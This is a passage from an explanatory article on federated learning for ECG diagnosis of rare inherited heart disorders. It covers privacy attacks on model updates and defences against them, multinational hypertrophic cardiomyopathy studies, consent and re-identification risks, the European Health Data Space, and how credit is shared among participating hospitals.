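Convolutional networks with many layers are harder to attack this way, and an update based on thousands of recordings blends them together. An attacker can still search for ECGs that would have produced a similar update. A hospital with five cases is the easiest target because its update combines data from so few patients.

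One defence is secure aggregation, in which hospitals add random numbers to their weights that cancel out in the sum, so the server learns only the average. With three hospitals, two could still work together to recover the third's weights by subtracting their own. Differential privacy goes further by adding noise that does not cancel. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) combined differential privacy with federated averaging to detect unusual ECGs in PTB-XL. Before the choice of privacy level was considered, the best federated network had an AUC of 0.782, and federated training matched or exceeded ordinary training on the whole collection.

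The recommended privacy setting is ε = 4, which lets one record change the probability of any result by a factor of up to roughly e^ε, or about 55. That is weak protection for a patient whose diagnosis must stay private. The ten hospitals were simulated by dividing up one German collection, with up to about 2,200 recordings each on average, so the test is little evidence of how the method would work at a real hospital with five cases.

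### Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy across real hospitals

The strongest evidence from real hospitals concerns hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, which is several times as common as long QT syndrome. In *Multinational Federated Learning Approach to Train ECG and Echocardiogram Models*, Goto, Solanki, John and colleagues (2022) trained networks across three academic centres in the United States and Japan without moving patients' data, and also tested them at a fourth.

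ECG networks trained at one centre had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on that centre's own patients. The network trained in Japan had AUCs of only 0.79 to 0.82 on American patients, while the federated ECG network reached 0.90 to 0.96 across all the centres. This is good evidence that training on varied patients helps, and that federated averaging can provide that benefit across countries. But the study used about 74,000 ECGs, so it provides little evidence about how well the method would work for hospitals that can each contribute only a handful of cases. There seems to be no comparable study of Brugada syndrome, long QT syndrome or CPVT.

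More recent work has moved towards deploying such models. The American Heart Association's *Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Federated Learning Implementation Platform* is a two-phase study that began in June 2024, planned to enrol 1,000 participants and was expected to finish in January 2026. Syfrah, a website that tracks trials, lists six active sites and marks the study as past its expected completion date. At the 2026 cardiology congress, a Yale speaker presented *Nationwide US federated deployment of artificial intelligence for multimodal screening* (2026), on a form of cardiac amyloidosis. Deployment is easier than training because each hospital runs a finished model on its own patients, without anyone having to average weights.

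### Consent and re-identification

European data-protection law treats health and genetic data as especially sensitive, so researchers need a patient's explicit consent or a legal exemption for research, and exemptions differ between countries. American ethics boards can waive consent for some studies of old records. Ruiz and colleagues worked under such a waiver at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where they started from 453,814 ECGs of 199,571 patients. Asking that many families for consent would have been impractical. Researchers who run a registry of a few hundred people with a rare disorder can ask each of them, and often must, because removing names does little to protect these patients' privacy.

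The city of a million people described at the start has about 100 residents with CPVT, 50 female and 50 male, born over a span of perhaps 80 years. If their birth years are spread evenly, about 54 of them are the only person with CPVT of their sex and birth year in the city. A neighbour who knew a woman's age and found her row in a published table would learn her diagnosis, and perhaps her gene variant, which her children may share. Sex and birth year would identify almost none of the city's thousands of patients with atrial fibrillation.

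The metadata file that goes with the Canadian long QT network has columns for date of birth, sex, ethnicity, hospital, date of the ECG and genetic type. Researchers need the hospital to check for shortcuts and the patient number to prevent leakage, but together the columns would single out nearly every patient. Yet the file has no column for family, so another team could not use it to keep relatives on the same side of a split.

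Even if a hospital deleted every column of patient details from a shared dataset, the ECG trace itself could identify a patient. *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) lists a public dataset called ECG-ID, with 2 to 20 short recordings from each of 90 people, which researchers use to identify individuals by their heartbeat. Someone who already had a person's ECG, from an insurance examination or a smartwatch, could look for a match in an open Brugada dataset. The Brugada pattern is intermittent, which might make matching harder, but it is not a reliable safeguard.

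### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space, in force since 26 March 2025, offers an option between open release and federated training. A researcher will apply to a national body for a permit. If it grants one, hospitals will have to supply the records, and the researcher will analyse them inside a secure computing environment, with names removed or replaced by codes. Patients do not have to consent, but they can opt out. The regulation permits training and testing algorithms on the records and forbids attempts to re-identify anyone.

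Under the regulation as adopted, most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029. For genetic data and some other categories, such as clinical-trial data, they apply from 26 March 2031. This order is awkward for long QT syndrome because a hospital may have to supply a patient's ECG two years before it has to supply the gene result that labels it.

Researchers may take only non-personal results out of the secure environment, and it is unclear when a trained network qualifies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, took the view in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and must be assessed case by case. A network trained on 57 Brugada patients would be less likely to pass than one trained on 57,000 people, because it is more likely to have memorised individual patients' data.

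### Who does the work and who gets the credit

Joining a federated study costs a small hospital almost as much as a large one. Both need ethical approval, a computer that can train the network, and someone to convert the files and check the labels. Hospital A, with 5 cases, therefore pays about eight times as much per case as hospital C, with 40. A also has the most to gain, because nobody can train a useful network on five patients. C could publish a study of its 40 cases alone, as many groups with similar numbers have done, and may see little reason to wait for the others.

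Authorship is the usual reward. Jiang and colleagues' paper has 17 authors, with affiliations that include Vancouver, Toronto and Montreal. Federated studies also need someone to make each hospital's data usable without sending them anywhere. *Federated Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of common heart disease in two Dutch population cohorts, credits one author with setting up the data node for one cohort and reviewing the manuscript. Hospitals could agree in advance on such credit and on the right to use the finished network. They could also agree to report its results separately for each hospital, so that A would find out whether a network trained mostly on C's patients works for its own patients.
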